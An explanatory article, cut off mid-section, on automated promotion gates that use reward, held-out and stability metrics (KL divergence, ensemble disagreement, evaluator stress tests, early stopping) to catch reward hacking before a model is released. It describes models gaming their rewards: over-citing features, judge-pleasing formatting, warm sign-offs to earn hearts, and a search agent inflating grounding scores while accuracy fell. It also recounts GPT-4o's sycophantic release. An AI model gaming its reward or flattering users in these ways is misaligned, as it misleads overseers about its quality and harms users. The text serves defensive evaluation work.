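# Automated promotion gates that detect reward hacking from reward and stability metrics

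## What a promotion gate is and how a system reaches it

A promotion gate is an automated check that decides whether a newly trained machine-learning model, the candidate, may move a step closer to replacing the model now in use, the incumbent. Developers set the gate's criteria before they see the candidate's results, and a candidate that fails them does not advance. Software teams have long run similar checks before a release. Models trained to maximize a score need extra care because they can raise the score without getting better at their job. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a gate that checks only the score will not detect it.

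### Training on a reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for a chatbot. Developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and update it to produce more responses like the higher-rated ones.

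*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists several sources for the ratings: reward models (second models that learn to predict which of two responses people prefer), AI judges that replace the human raters, and programs such as unit tests or maths checkers. Each supplies a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the intended objective, which is what the makers actually want. Every proxy leaves out part of that objective. For instance, a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same mark to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

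Training on the intended objective is rarely an option. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) explains why for a customer-service agent at Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan. The company cares about user satisfaction, but most customers never rate their conversation. The ratings it does get come only at the end, and they also reflect late couriers and cold food. The team therefore decided against training on any reward based on these ratings. Even researchers who only want to check a model's quality have to approximate the objective, using independently written tests or expert review. Such a check is a held-out measure as long as nobody has used it to train or select the candidate.

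Suppose a company trains a support assistant on user ratings. Solving people's problems raises the ratings, but so do flattery and cheerful goodbyes, which are easier to learn. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with Meta's chatbot, where users can attach a heart to a reply. About 0.1% of replies receive one. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the candidate with the most weight on hearts earned 28% more of them than the baseline. Its helpfulness score had fallen in offline tests, and when the team read its replies, the most noticeable change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the team pushed this training too far, the models kept signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left hearts when they ended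 a conversation on a warm note, so a warm goodbye was an easy way to earn them.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes the usual sign of over-optimisation as a proxy reward that keeps rising while independently assessed quality falls. Reward hacking is the broader term, since it also covers tricks that raise the score without changing quality. In a production case Wahi describes, one prompt change raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Wang and colleagues define hacking more narrowly, requiring that it damage the true objective. The broader definition suits release decisions better, because replacing a working system for no benefit is already a loss.

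### From candidate to production

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different moments. The checkpoint that developers propose for release is the candidate. A candidate can also be a revised prompt or a new version of a whole agent, as in Wahi's case, where the model's weights need not change.

The candidate then passes through three stages. In development, it is run on stored test cases, with no users involved. In staging, it handles real traffic under tight limits. In production, it serves all users. A gate separates each stage from the next, and the gates use different criteria because different evidence is available at each one.

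At Keeta, every candidate first works through the same 559 simulated customer conversations. A separate program tracks orders and refunds, so the candidate gets credit for a refund only if the refund went through. An outside AI model then searches the transcripts for errors. The gate averages the share of cases passed and the share of conversations free of confirmed errors, and this average must at least match that of the in-house version already in service. A candidate that passes then handles part of the live traffic alongside the commercial model that Keeta wants to replace. A person gives the final approval, and the previous version stays available as a fallback.

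One failed experiment shows why the gate uses both numbers. Jiang and colleagues trained a variant with a confirmed-error rate of 1.88%, slightly better than the 1.97% of the version they went on to deploy. The variant had collapsed into handing customers to human staff in its first turn, so it made few decisions that could be wrong. It passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, and its average was 56.61, compared with 96.07 for the deployed version. A gate that used only the error rate would still have preferred the variant. This was a broken model rather than reward hacking proper, because nobody had trained it to lower the error rate.

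### What the gate reads

Most metrics that reach a gate fall into two groups. The first, reward-like metrics, are scores meant to track quality, such as reward model scores, test pass rates, judge ratings, and user approval. They might reveal hacking because if a proxy reward rises while other quality scores stay flat, something other than better work probably caused the rise.

Stability metrics record how much, or how erratically, the system has changed. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the candidate's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model. Entropy measures how varied the outputs are, and reward variance measures how much the reward differs between attempts. These metrics might reveal hacking even if nobody had thought to test for the specific trick, because a trick that exploits the scorer can move a model far from its starting behaviour or replace its other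 ways of responding.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide based on training runs on one or a few GPUs, combines reward and stability metrics in a single gate. To pass, a candidate must beat its starting model on at least 500 held-out cases, its reward variance must not have collapsed, its KL divergence must be under a ceiling, and it must make few formatting errors. Low entropy alone triggers a further test but does not block the release.

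### A complete set of rules

Suppose a customer asks a software company's coding assistant why the search interface keeps returning server errors, and the assistant replies with a fix. The code compiles and runs, the unit tests pass, and the reward model rates the reply as relevant and fluent. But only a separate version check catches that the fix calls a function the current release has deprecated, and that it doesn't state which version it needs.

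To watch for such failures at scale, the team sorts its test cases into slices, each covering one kind of task or behaviour, and scores each slice separately, because an overall average can hide a large drop in one slice. If a slice makes up 5% of the test and its pass rate drops from 90% to 50%, the average falls by only two points.

The rules for leaving development might then look like this:

| Rule | The candidate advances only if | What the rule guards against |
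|---|---|---|
| Aggregate quality | its pass rate over all cases clears a set bar | general decline |
| Protected slices | it does no worse than the incumbent on search-interface fixes and version statements | losses that the average hides |
| Safety | its share of unsafe replies stays under a strict cap | harm traded for quality |
| Format | the lower end of the confidence interval for well-formed replies clears a floor | a lucky result on few cases |
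| Target skill | it improves by a meaningful margin on the skill that prompted the retraining | a release with no purpose |
| Cost | its cost per reply stays within budget | gains bought with expensive outputs |

The candidate must meet all six criteria. A large gain in average quality does not make up for a safety breach, and a candidate that is safe and cheap but no better at the target skill stays in development. Some teams check results at a finer level than the slice. *AgentDevel* (2026), which treats each new version of an agent as a software release, compares results case by case and counts breaking previously working cases as a release accident.

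The rules are of little use if repeating the test gives different numbers, so the team freezes the test environment, including any documents the assistant looks up. Verma calls choosing thresholds after seeing the results "a reward hack on yourself", so the team also sets them in advance and keeps them fixed.

The first of these six rules will favour a hacked model if the aggregate score comes from the same reward model that trained the candidate, because hacking will push that score up. The protected slices are better at catching hacks, provided nobody trained on them, but they cover only failures that someone foresaw. None of the six rules uses a stability metric, and a team worried about unforeseen hacks would probably add one.

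A candidate that passes enters staging and begins a shadow run. It processes live requests, for example at least 5,000 within 24 hours, while customers still receive the incumbent's replies. The team records the candidate's outputs and compares them with the incumbent's, or with those of human staff if people still do the work. A second set of rules then determines whether the candidate may become a canary, a version that serves a small share of live traffic. If the metrics worsen, the incumbent automatically takes back that traffic.

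### False promotions and false blocks

A gate can fail in two ways. It can promote a candidate that is no better than the incumbent on the intended objective (a false promotion), or it can block one that is better (a false block).

A false promotion mostly harms users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users in a live test had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the evaluation and live-test results. It later said that this decision was wrong. Its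 early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem and that the feedback reward had likely amplified it.

False promotions also happen without reward hacking. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, studied updates to ordinary prediction models, some of them clinical, under the common rule of accepting any update that raises the validation score. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on held-out data. Picking the best of many candidates on noisy data and then judging it on the same data was enough to produce these errors. In a clinic, such a mistake can affect patients whose screening or diagnosis depends on the model.

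A false block first hurts the developers, who lose the work and the computing time, and then users, who keep the weaker system. The loss can be large. At Keeta, moving all traffic to the in-house model cut the serving cost per order by 70.5%, which a false block would have prevented. False blocks are also harder to notice than false promotions, because a model that never ships causes no incidents to report.

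A gate can promote a worse candidate or hold back a better one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) simulated this for systems that answer questions from a company's documents, using test sets of 20 to 200 cases. A simple rule that tolerated an observed drop of up to three points promoted 29.3% to 41.8% of the truly worse candidates. A stricter statistical gate reduced that to between 22.2% and 35.1%, but it also held back more of the truly better candidates. With 20 test cases, it promoted 71.5% of the better candidates, compared with 76.7% under the simple rule. Zeloni and colleagues accept this trade because an unnecessary review takes up a consultant's time, while a silently promoted regression causes a production incident. Their gate can also avoid both errors in doubtful cases by sending a candidate to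 manual review, or by declaring it not evaluable when evidence is missing.

The two papers disagree about how to treat a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent. Zeloni and colleagues count holding it back as a false alarm. Sunaryono counts promoting it as an error, because replacing a running model carries cost and risk even when nothing improves. Sunaryono's convention seems safer when reward hacking is a concern, because a candidate that hacks its reward can score higher on the proxy while being only as good as the incumbent.

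### Monitoring before and after the gate

Developers also watch many of the same numbers during training. In Verma's set-up, a live health monitor tracks the floors and ceilings throughout the run, and the promotion decision uses the same measures at the end. The monitor helps developers decide whether to stop or adjust a run that is going wrong, while the gate determines whether a finished candidate should replace a system that already works. However, once developers have used a measure to steer a run, it no longer counts as held out. *AgentDevel* keeps its final test set out of every gating decision too, and uses it only for a single evaluation after development ends.

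Monitoring after release detects problems only once the model has reached users. OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for several days, even though the monitoring worked.

Keeta inspects live conversations around the clock and uses the failures it finds to train the next candidate. The team takes the cases for its promotion test from a separate source and never mixes the two, because a candidate trained on the test cases could pass them without having improved.

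## Why a rising reward can mean improvement or reward hacking

Training reward can rise just as steadily when a model is learning to exploit flaws in its scorer as when it is getting better at the intended task.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) produced both cases in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. An AI judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In each subject, one run used a weak judge and another used a strong one, with all other settings the same. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same answers.

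The training reward rose in all four runs and peaked at the last checkpoint or within 25 steps of it, so the team could not have used reward alone to decide which runs to stop. The panel's scores also kept rising under the strong judge, but under the weak judge they peaked midway through training and then stalled or declined.

### A stand-in for human judgement

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard account of this pattern. Tracking how a proxy reward diverges from the intended objective requires measuring both at many points, and paying people to rate answers at every point is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons,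 optimised a language model against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

This set-up defines the gold score as the intended objective, so the proxy's errors are fully visible. But this also means the experiment leaves out a second source of error, the difference between the answers that human raters pick and what people actually want.

The team optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which does not change the model's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a question, and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation against the proxy. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer selected from 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The answer selected from 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold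 score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy (at n = 30,000 the gold score was back up to 0.55), and a clean trend appears only in averages over many questions.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far each optimised model had moved from its starting point, using KL divergence. For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the distance. Let u be the fraction of the model's possible answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density under best-of-n, which is log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so

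KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This comes to 5.9 nats with n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats with n = 60,000. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. For example, a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability never moves more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is close when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long replies.

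### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rises and then falls as the model moves away from its start. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting model's score to zero, they fitted two formulas:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gains and β governs how quickly they turn into losses. The team chose these forms by trial and error. But they had seen data only up to n = 1,000 when they used the best-of-n formula to predict the results up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. The reinforcement-learning formula breaks down very close to the start, where its slope becomes infinite.

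Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1). The best-of-n curve falls back to the starting model's level at twice the peak distance, and the reinforcement-learning curve does so at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Values of α and β for one method do not apply to the other, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to achieve the same gain.

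A larger proxy reward model has a smaller β, so it allows more optimisation before quality drops. A larger language model makes little difference, because quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for the 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameter models.

In practice, a developer can plot only the proxy score. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for this score, but at larger distances it grew roughly linearly with d and did not start to fall where the gold score did.

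Suppose a best-of-n system has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and each row below is a version the team could release.

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers sampled, n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Gao and colleagues measured best-of-n only up to a distance of about 3.2, so the last two rows extend the formula beyond their data. Those rows also assume more samples than anyone would draw in practice, but they are useful for showing the general pattern.

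Suppose the candidate is the version at d = 4. It beats the starting model by 0.8, so a gate that compares the two would promote it. It loses to the earlier version at d = 2.5 by 0.45, so a gate that compares it with that version would block it. It ties with the version at d = 1, despite millions of times more sampling. If the gate compared proxy scores instead, the candidate would beat all three.

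A release decision should compare the candidate with the incumbent. If the version at d = 2.5 is already in service, promoting the candidate is a false promotion, even though the candidate is better than the starting model. Verma's gate, described earlier, requires a win over the starting model on held-out cases, and this candidate would meet that requirement. Even when the starting model is the incumbent, a team that looks only at the final version releases a smaller improvement than it would have by choosing the version at d = 2.5.

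This happens in real training runs too. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their medical models on HealthBench, a separate set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain over the starting model, so it still beat the starting model but was worse than the step-200 checkpoint.

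### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the proxy alone would not produce these curves. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. Picking answers with high proxy scores then selects for both quality and noise. On average, the share of any proxy gain that is real equals the gold score's variance divided by the sum of the two variances, so if the variances are equal, half the gain is real. The average gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A gate that used the proxy would overestimate the candidate's lead but would still, on average, choose the better model.

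Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to a shift in the model's answers. As optimisation continues, the answers become unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the patterns the proxy learned stop holding. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers long after extra length has stopped helping. Choosing the candidate with the higher reward can then mean choosing the worse model.

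*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) proved that, under fairly general assumptions, the true quality of best-of-n can follow one of four paths as n grows. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The proxy reward rises in all four cases. Of these paths, experiments continue to find the rise followed by a fall, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) did for standard best-of-n.

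A gap between the proxy and "gold" scores may only mean that the gold scorer is stricter, but a fixed difference in strictness can't explain why one score falls while the other rises. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) considered this in *Rubric Dropout* for models trained on medical rubrics. Both their training judge and a stronger judge marked the same answers to HealthBench's hardest questions every 20 steps. The two scores rose together at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score went on to reach 72%. Yang and colleagues concede that a judge whose errors change as the model changes could still produce this pattern. The answers themselves had also become more uniform and template-like, as one would expect from a model that had found shortcuts.

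Their results also show that a high training reward can be a poor measure of a model's quality. Late in training, the medical model with 8 billion parameters earned an average training reward of 98.0%, but the stronger judge gave it 28.2%. The figures were 96.9% and 23.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 97.2% and 16.3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Part of the gap arises because the test questions were harder than the training questions. But the reward and the judge also ranked the two smaller models differently, with the smallest earning a slightly higher reward than the middle one and a much lower score from the judge.

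Gold scores also have limits. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers covered more ground but were longer, less relevant and less accurate. So even in the run that looked like plain improvement, the model had improved mainly at what the rubric listed.

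### What a KL penalty changes

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, but this may not make the reward more trustworthy. Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths and found that, at any given KL divergence, the penalised models had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones, but their gold scores were not measurably better. The penalty kept the model from moving as far, which they compared to stopping training early. They cautioned that the result might depend heavily on their training settings.

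If the finding holds more widely, rewards are harder to compare. When two candidates have moved equally far, the one trained with the penalty can have a higher reward without being any better.

In theory, a model can hack its reward while its behaviour hardly changes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. A model could behave normally almost all the time and, with a tiny probability c/t, write an answer that the proxy wrongly scores at t. These answers add about c to the average reward, and c can be any size. As t grows, the answers become rarer and the KL divergence from the original model shrinks towards zero, but the average reward stays high and the model is no more useful than before.

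Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined, so their result is a warning about what could happen with other rewards. It also means that a gate that uses KL divergence as a criterion can't treat a small value as proof that a high reward is genuine.

### What later work has added

Gao and colleagues studied systems with a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), instead train the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this avoids overoptimisation. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using three of these methods and seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 judged how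 often the models' summaries were better than reference summaries.

Quality again rose and then fell. In the runs where the model was freest to move away from its starting point, quality peaked after only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for either equation. The training statistics did not make up for the missing reward. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which a model ranked preferred answers above rejected ones was clearly related to the quality of its summaries.

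A newer theory addresses a question that the 2022 laws left open, namely how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, showed that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence the model may use. While K is the smaller term, the gain grows with √K, which is the d of the older formulas. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more benefit, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to pick out still better answers. The KL limit should therefore grow in line with log M. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

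Aouad and colleagues tested how this law depends on data size, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score at each data size closely followed the predicted curve (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), although a plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxies. They have not yet tested the law with human raters or on models trained with reinforcement learning. The law describes the best achievable gain, not how fast quality falls afterwards, so it does not replace the 2022 curves. A team could use it to judge roughly when a rising reward deserves more suspicion, but not to calculate an exact limit, because the full formula depends on quantities the team would have to estimate.

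### A search agent that got worse as its reward rose

Verma describes a run in which the reward tracked real progress only at first. The model was a search agent, which answers questions by looking up passages in a document collection. Its reward was the sum of five terms. The agent gained points for overlap with the correct answer and for using words found in the retrieved passages (grounding), and lost points for using too many searches, repeating queries and making malformed tool calls. All five terms counted whether or not the answer was right, so the agent could raise its reward by appearing careful.

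At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of held-out questions, averaged across test sets. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score was about 88%, but its accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into answers that hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggested that the reward itself was the cause.

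The book's timeline shows real early progress, then a measured fall in accuracy between steps 500 and 1,000, though its summary says the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A gate that compared rewards at steps 500 and 1,000 would have promoted the worse agent. Verma found the problem by measuring accuracy separately, on questions outside the training set. Changing the weights of the five terms would only have moved the loophole, so Verma changed the formula to make the other four terms count only to the extent that the answer was correct.

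A model can also improve while its reward stays flat. This sometimes happened in Verma's runs, where the training curves trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. In a separate maths run, a 32-billion-parameter model had zero loss on 70% of its steps because all its attempts at a problem had earned the same reward, which gave it nothing to learn from. It still learned steadily on the other steps. A gate that required a rising reward could therefore wrongly block models as well as wrongly promote them. Verma warns that the lag will differ between systems and advises teams to measure it on their own runs before using it to decide when to stop.

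## Comparing the reward with measures the system was not trained on

Verma found the search agent's decline by checking its accuracy on questions outside the training set. A promotion gate can make a similar comparison for every candidate, between the change in training reward and the change in another measure of quality. A large gap between the two is a reason to block or investigate the candidate.

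A second measure, which the system was not trained on, also has errors. Suppose replacing the incumbent with the candidate changes true quality by Q. On a common scale, the training reward changes by Q + E₁ and the second measure by Q + E₂, where E₁ and E₂ are the changes in their errors. The gap between these two changes is E₁ − E₂, so any error that both measures share cancels out. The second measure helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the reward, and a small gap does not prove that the candidate has improved.

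### A held-out task score

The most direct second measure is the candidate's score on tasks it never trained on, marked against known answers. This score can expose a candidate that has learned to earn more reward without getting better at the work. It fails when the marking misses the same errors as the reward.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each explanation had to cite the features of the request that determined the decision. One training reward did not penalise citing irrelevant features, and the model trained on it learned to cite nearly every feature. The team then tested its models on real access policies the models had never seen, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of cited features that were relevant) with recall (the share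 of relevant features that were cited).

The hacked model had the highest F1, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for models trained on an exact reward. Its high recall (0.965) offset its precision of 0.702, which tied for the lowest. The F1 scores were too close to rank the models reliably, but F1 alone would have given a gate no reason to block the hacked model. Its low precision would have been a reason if it had been reported separately.

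### Stopping after two falls

A team can also follow a held-out score during training and act when it drops. *EvalStop*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), automates this for cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. The platform scores each run on a held-out benchmark at regular intervals. If the score drops twice in a row, the platform ends the run and keeps the best checkpoint.

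For example, a run with scores of 0.60, 0.66, 0.65, 0.67, 0.64 and 0.61 would end at the sixth score. The single drop to 0.65 would not end it, because the next score was higher. The platform would keep the checkpoint that scored 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator with 200 training jobs, about 80% of which used reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 60% of those runs, the hacked ones, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined. In the healthy runs, the score rose until the end, apart from random noise. The rule's inputs did not include which runs were hacked.

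| Rule | Precision: stopped runs that were hacked | Recall: hacked runs that it stopped | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after two consecutive falls | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop every reinforcement-learning run at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |

The simulator favours the two-falls rule. Its designers made hacked runs decline and healthy runs rise, so noise was the only source of error for a rule based on declines. They also made the training loss level off at about the same stage in both kinds of run, so the loss rule had almost no basis for distinguishing them.

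The false-positive rates also look too low. The third rule stopped every healthy reinforcement-learning run, yet its rate is 64.5% rather than 100%, apparently because the calculation counts other kinds of training job, in which the simulator included no hacking, as healthy runs. Without them, the rate for the two-falls rule would rise from 1.5% to about 2.3% (1.5 divided by 0.645), which is still low.

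Noise has a larger effect. When its standard deviation was 0.05, the top of the range that Zhang and colleagues consider realistic, recall was 88.9% and the false-positive rate was 7.2%. At 0.12, recall was 69.6% and the false-positive rate was 14.0%. Precision, the share of stopped runs that were hacked, also fell from 98.3% to 89.1% when only 20% of the reinforcement-learning runs were hacked.

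Real runs can also level off, which the simulated healthy runs did not do. Suppose a model's quality has stopped changing and only independent noise moves its scores. Three scores can come in six equally likely orders, one of which is two falls in a row, so the rule has a 1 in 6 chance of stopping the run by the third score. With six scores, 371 of the 720 possible orders contain two consecutive falls, so the rule would stop about 52% of such runs. Stopping them wastes little, because the platform keeps the best checkpoint, but a gate that treated every stop as evidence of hacking would block many sound candidates.

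The right number of falls also depends on how often the team evaluates. The simulator scored each run after every 15% of its length, which left few scores after the peak. Requiring four falls instead of two reduced the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 2. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is a replay on real training records.

Even on real runs, the rule would miss hacks that leave quality unchanged, such as the prompt change in Wahi's production case. The gate also needs a new held-out score, because this one has already influenced the run.

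### A second reward model, or several

When open-ended writing has no known answers to mark against, a team can instead score the candidate's outputs with a reward model or AI judge that was not used in training, as Yang and colleagues did with their stronger judge. This takes little effort, but the second scorer may reward the same flaws as the first.

An ensemble extends the idea to several reward models, often trained on the same human comparisons from different random starting points. Each one scores every output, and the gate records how much the scores differ. On outputs like those in their training data, the models should mostly agree. On unfamiliar outputs, each may err in its own way, so wide disagreement suggests that a high score deserves little trust. (Looking for outliers inside a single reward model is a related check, which belongs with the stability metrics.)

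Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. Write the score from model i as

sᵢ = q + b + eᵢ

where q is the output's true quality, b is the error that all the models share, and eᵢ is the model's own error. The differences between scores depend only on the eᵢ. Averaging more models shrinks the effect of the eᵢ but leaves b as it was.

Suppose three reward models all learned from raters who preferred longer answers. They score a padded answer at 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, but its true quality is 0.50. The scores are close together, so the answer passes a disagreement check. Using the lowest score, a common precaution, still overrates it by 0.38. Training the models from different random starting points does not remove this error, because it comes from the raters. An ensemble has a better chance of catching it if its models learned from different people or if one of them checks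 facts instead of predicting preferences.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) compares ensemble disagreement with other ways of detecting outputs that scored well without being good. It tests each method against human labels for 1,200 cases. Disagreement achieved an F1 of 0.687, compared with 0.534 for length alone and 0.694 for tracking how well the judge's scores matched human ratings. The best single system, built around the paper's own method, achieved 0.734.

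### Varying style and content separately

That method, the evaluator stress test, checks whether a high score depends on an answer's appearance. AI judges often favour headers and bullet points, so a model can raise its score by adding them. The test works as follows:

1. The judge scores the original answer.
2. A program writes five versions with the same meaning and a different layout, for instance by removing headers or turning paragraphs into bullet points. Their length stays within 5% of the original. The average drop in score is the format sensitivity, F.
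3. The program writes five versions with the same layout and altered content, by paraphrasing the answer or extracting its key information. The average drop in score is the content sensitivity, C.
4. The program calculates G = F / (F + C), with a tiny constant added to the denominator, and flags the answer if G is above 0.6.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave an answer 8.1 out of 10 and people gave it 7.9. F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G was about 0.35 and the answer passed. Another answer got 8.2 from the judge but only 5.1 from people, because it had neat headers but repetitive content. F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, which means the altered content scored higher than the original.

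The second example also shows a problem with the formula. Akter and colleagues describe G as lying between 0 and 1, but these values give 1.63. If C were slightly more negative than −F, G would be negative and the answer would pass. A team that adopts the test needs a separate rule for negative values. It should also expect some noise when both sensitivities are small, since faithfully paraphrasing a good answer should not lower its score much.

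The test depends on rewriting the layout without changing the meaning. Automatic checks compare each version with the original, and human reviewers agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of a sample. When the versions failed these checks, the false-positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

Akter and colleagues trained language models on four tasks, including summarisation and answering questions with citations. The judges were GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, both now several generations old. The full system combined the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings and one that checks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning.

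The paper reports an overall precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, but these are the same as the figures for its best combination of task and judge. Across all eight combinations, precision averages about 72% and recall about 76%, which fits the F1 of 0.734 in the comparison with other methods. Without the stress test, F1 fell to 0.694.

The team also built 450 cases of hacks that do not depend on layout. The stress test found few of them, while the correlation tracker found most:

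| Type of hack | Found by the stress test | Found by the correlation tracker | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format tricks | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Sycophantic agreement | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Made-up citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

When a program rearranges a false statement into bullet points, the statement is still false, and the judge still rates it as true. The stress test can therefore support a gate only against the kinds of exploit that its variations cover. A passing result provides almost no evidence about sycophancy, the fault that OpenAI's deployment tests missed in GPT-4o.

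The tracker can also give an early warning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the tracker raised an alarm at the fourth. Across the experiments, the alarm typically came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Akter and colleagues say the system needs no new human labels after its initial calibration, but tracking a correlation with human ratings requires either more ratings or a substitute for them.

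### Auditing the verifier before training

The checks so far measure what a model has already learned. A team can also test the scorer before training to find out which behaviour it would reward by mistake.

Arunkumar and colleagues could do this precisely because the correct answers in their access-control task are computable. A request has ten features with 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features justify each decision. The team wrote explanations of known quality, from accurate ones to padded and irrelevant ones, and had each verifier score them. They then calculated two numbers:

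- **Selection error** is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error.
- **The signed gap** is the verifier's average score minus the true average. A positive gap makes the verifier optimistic and a negative one makes it pessimistic.

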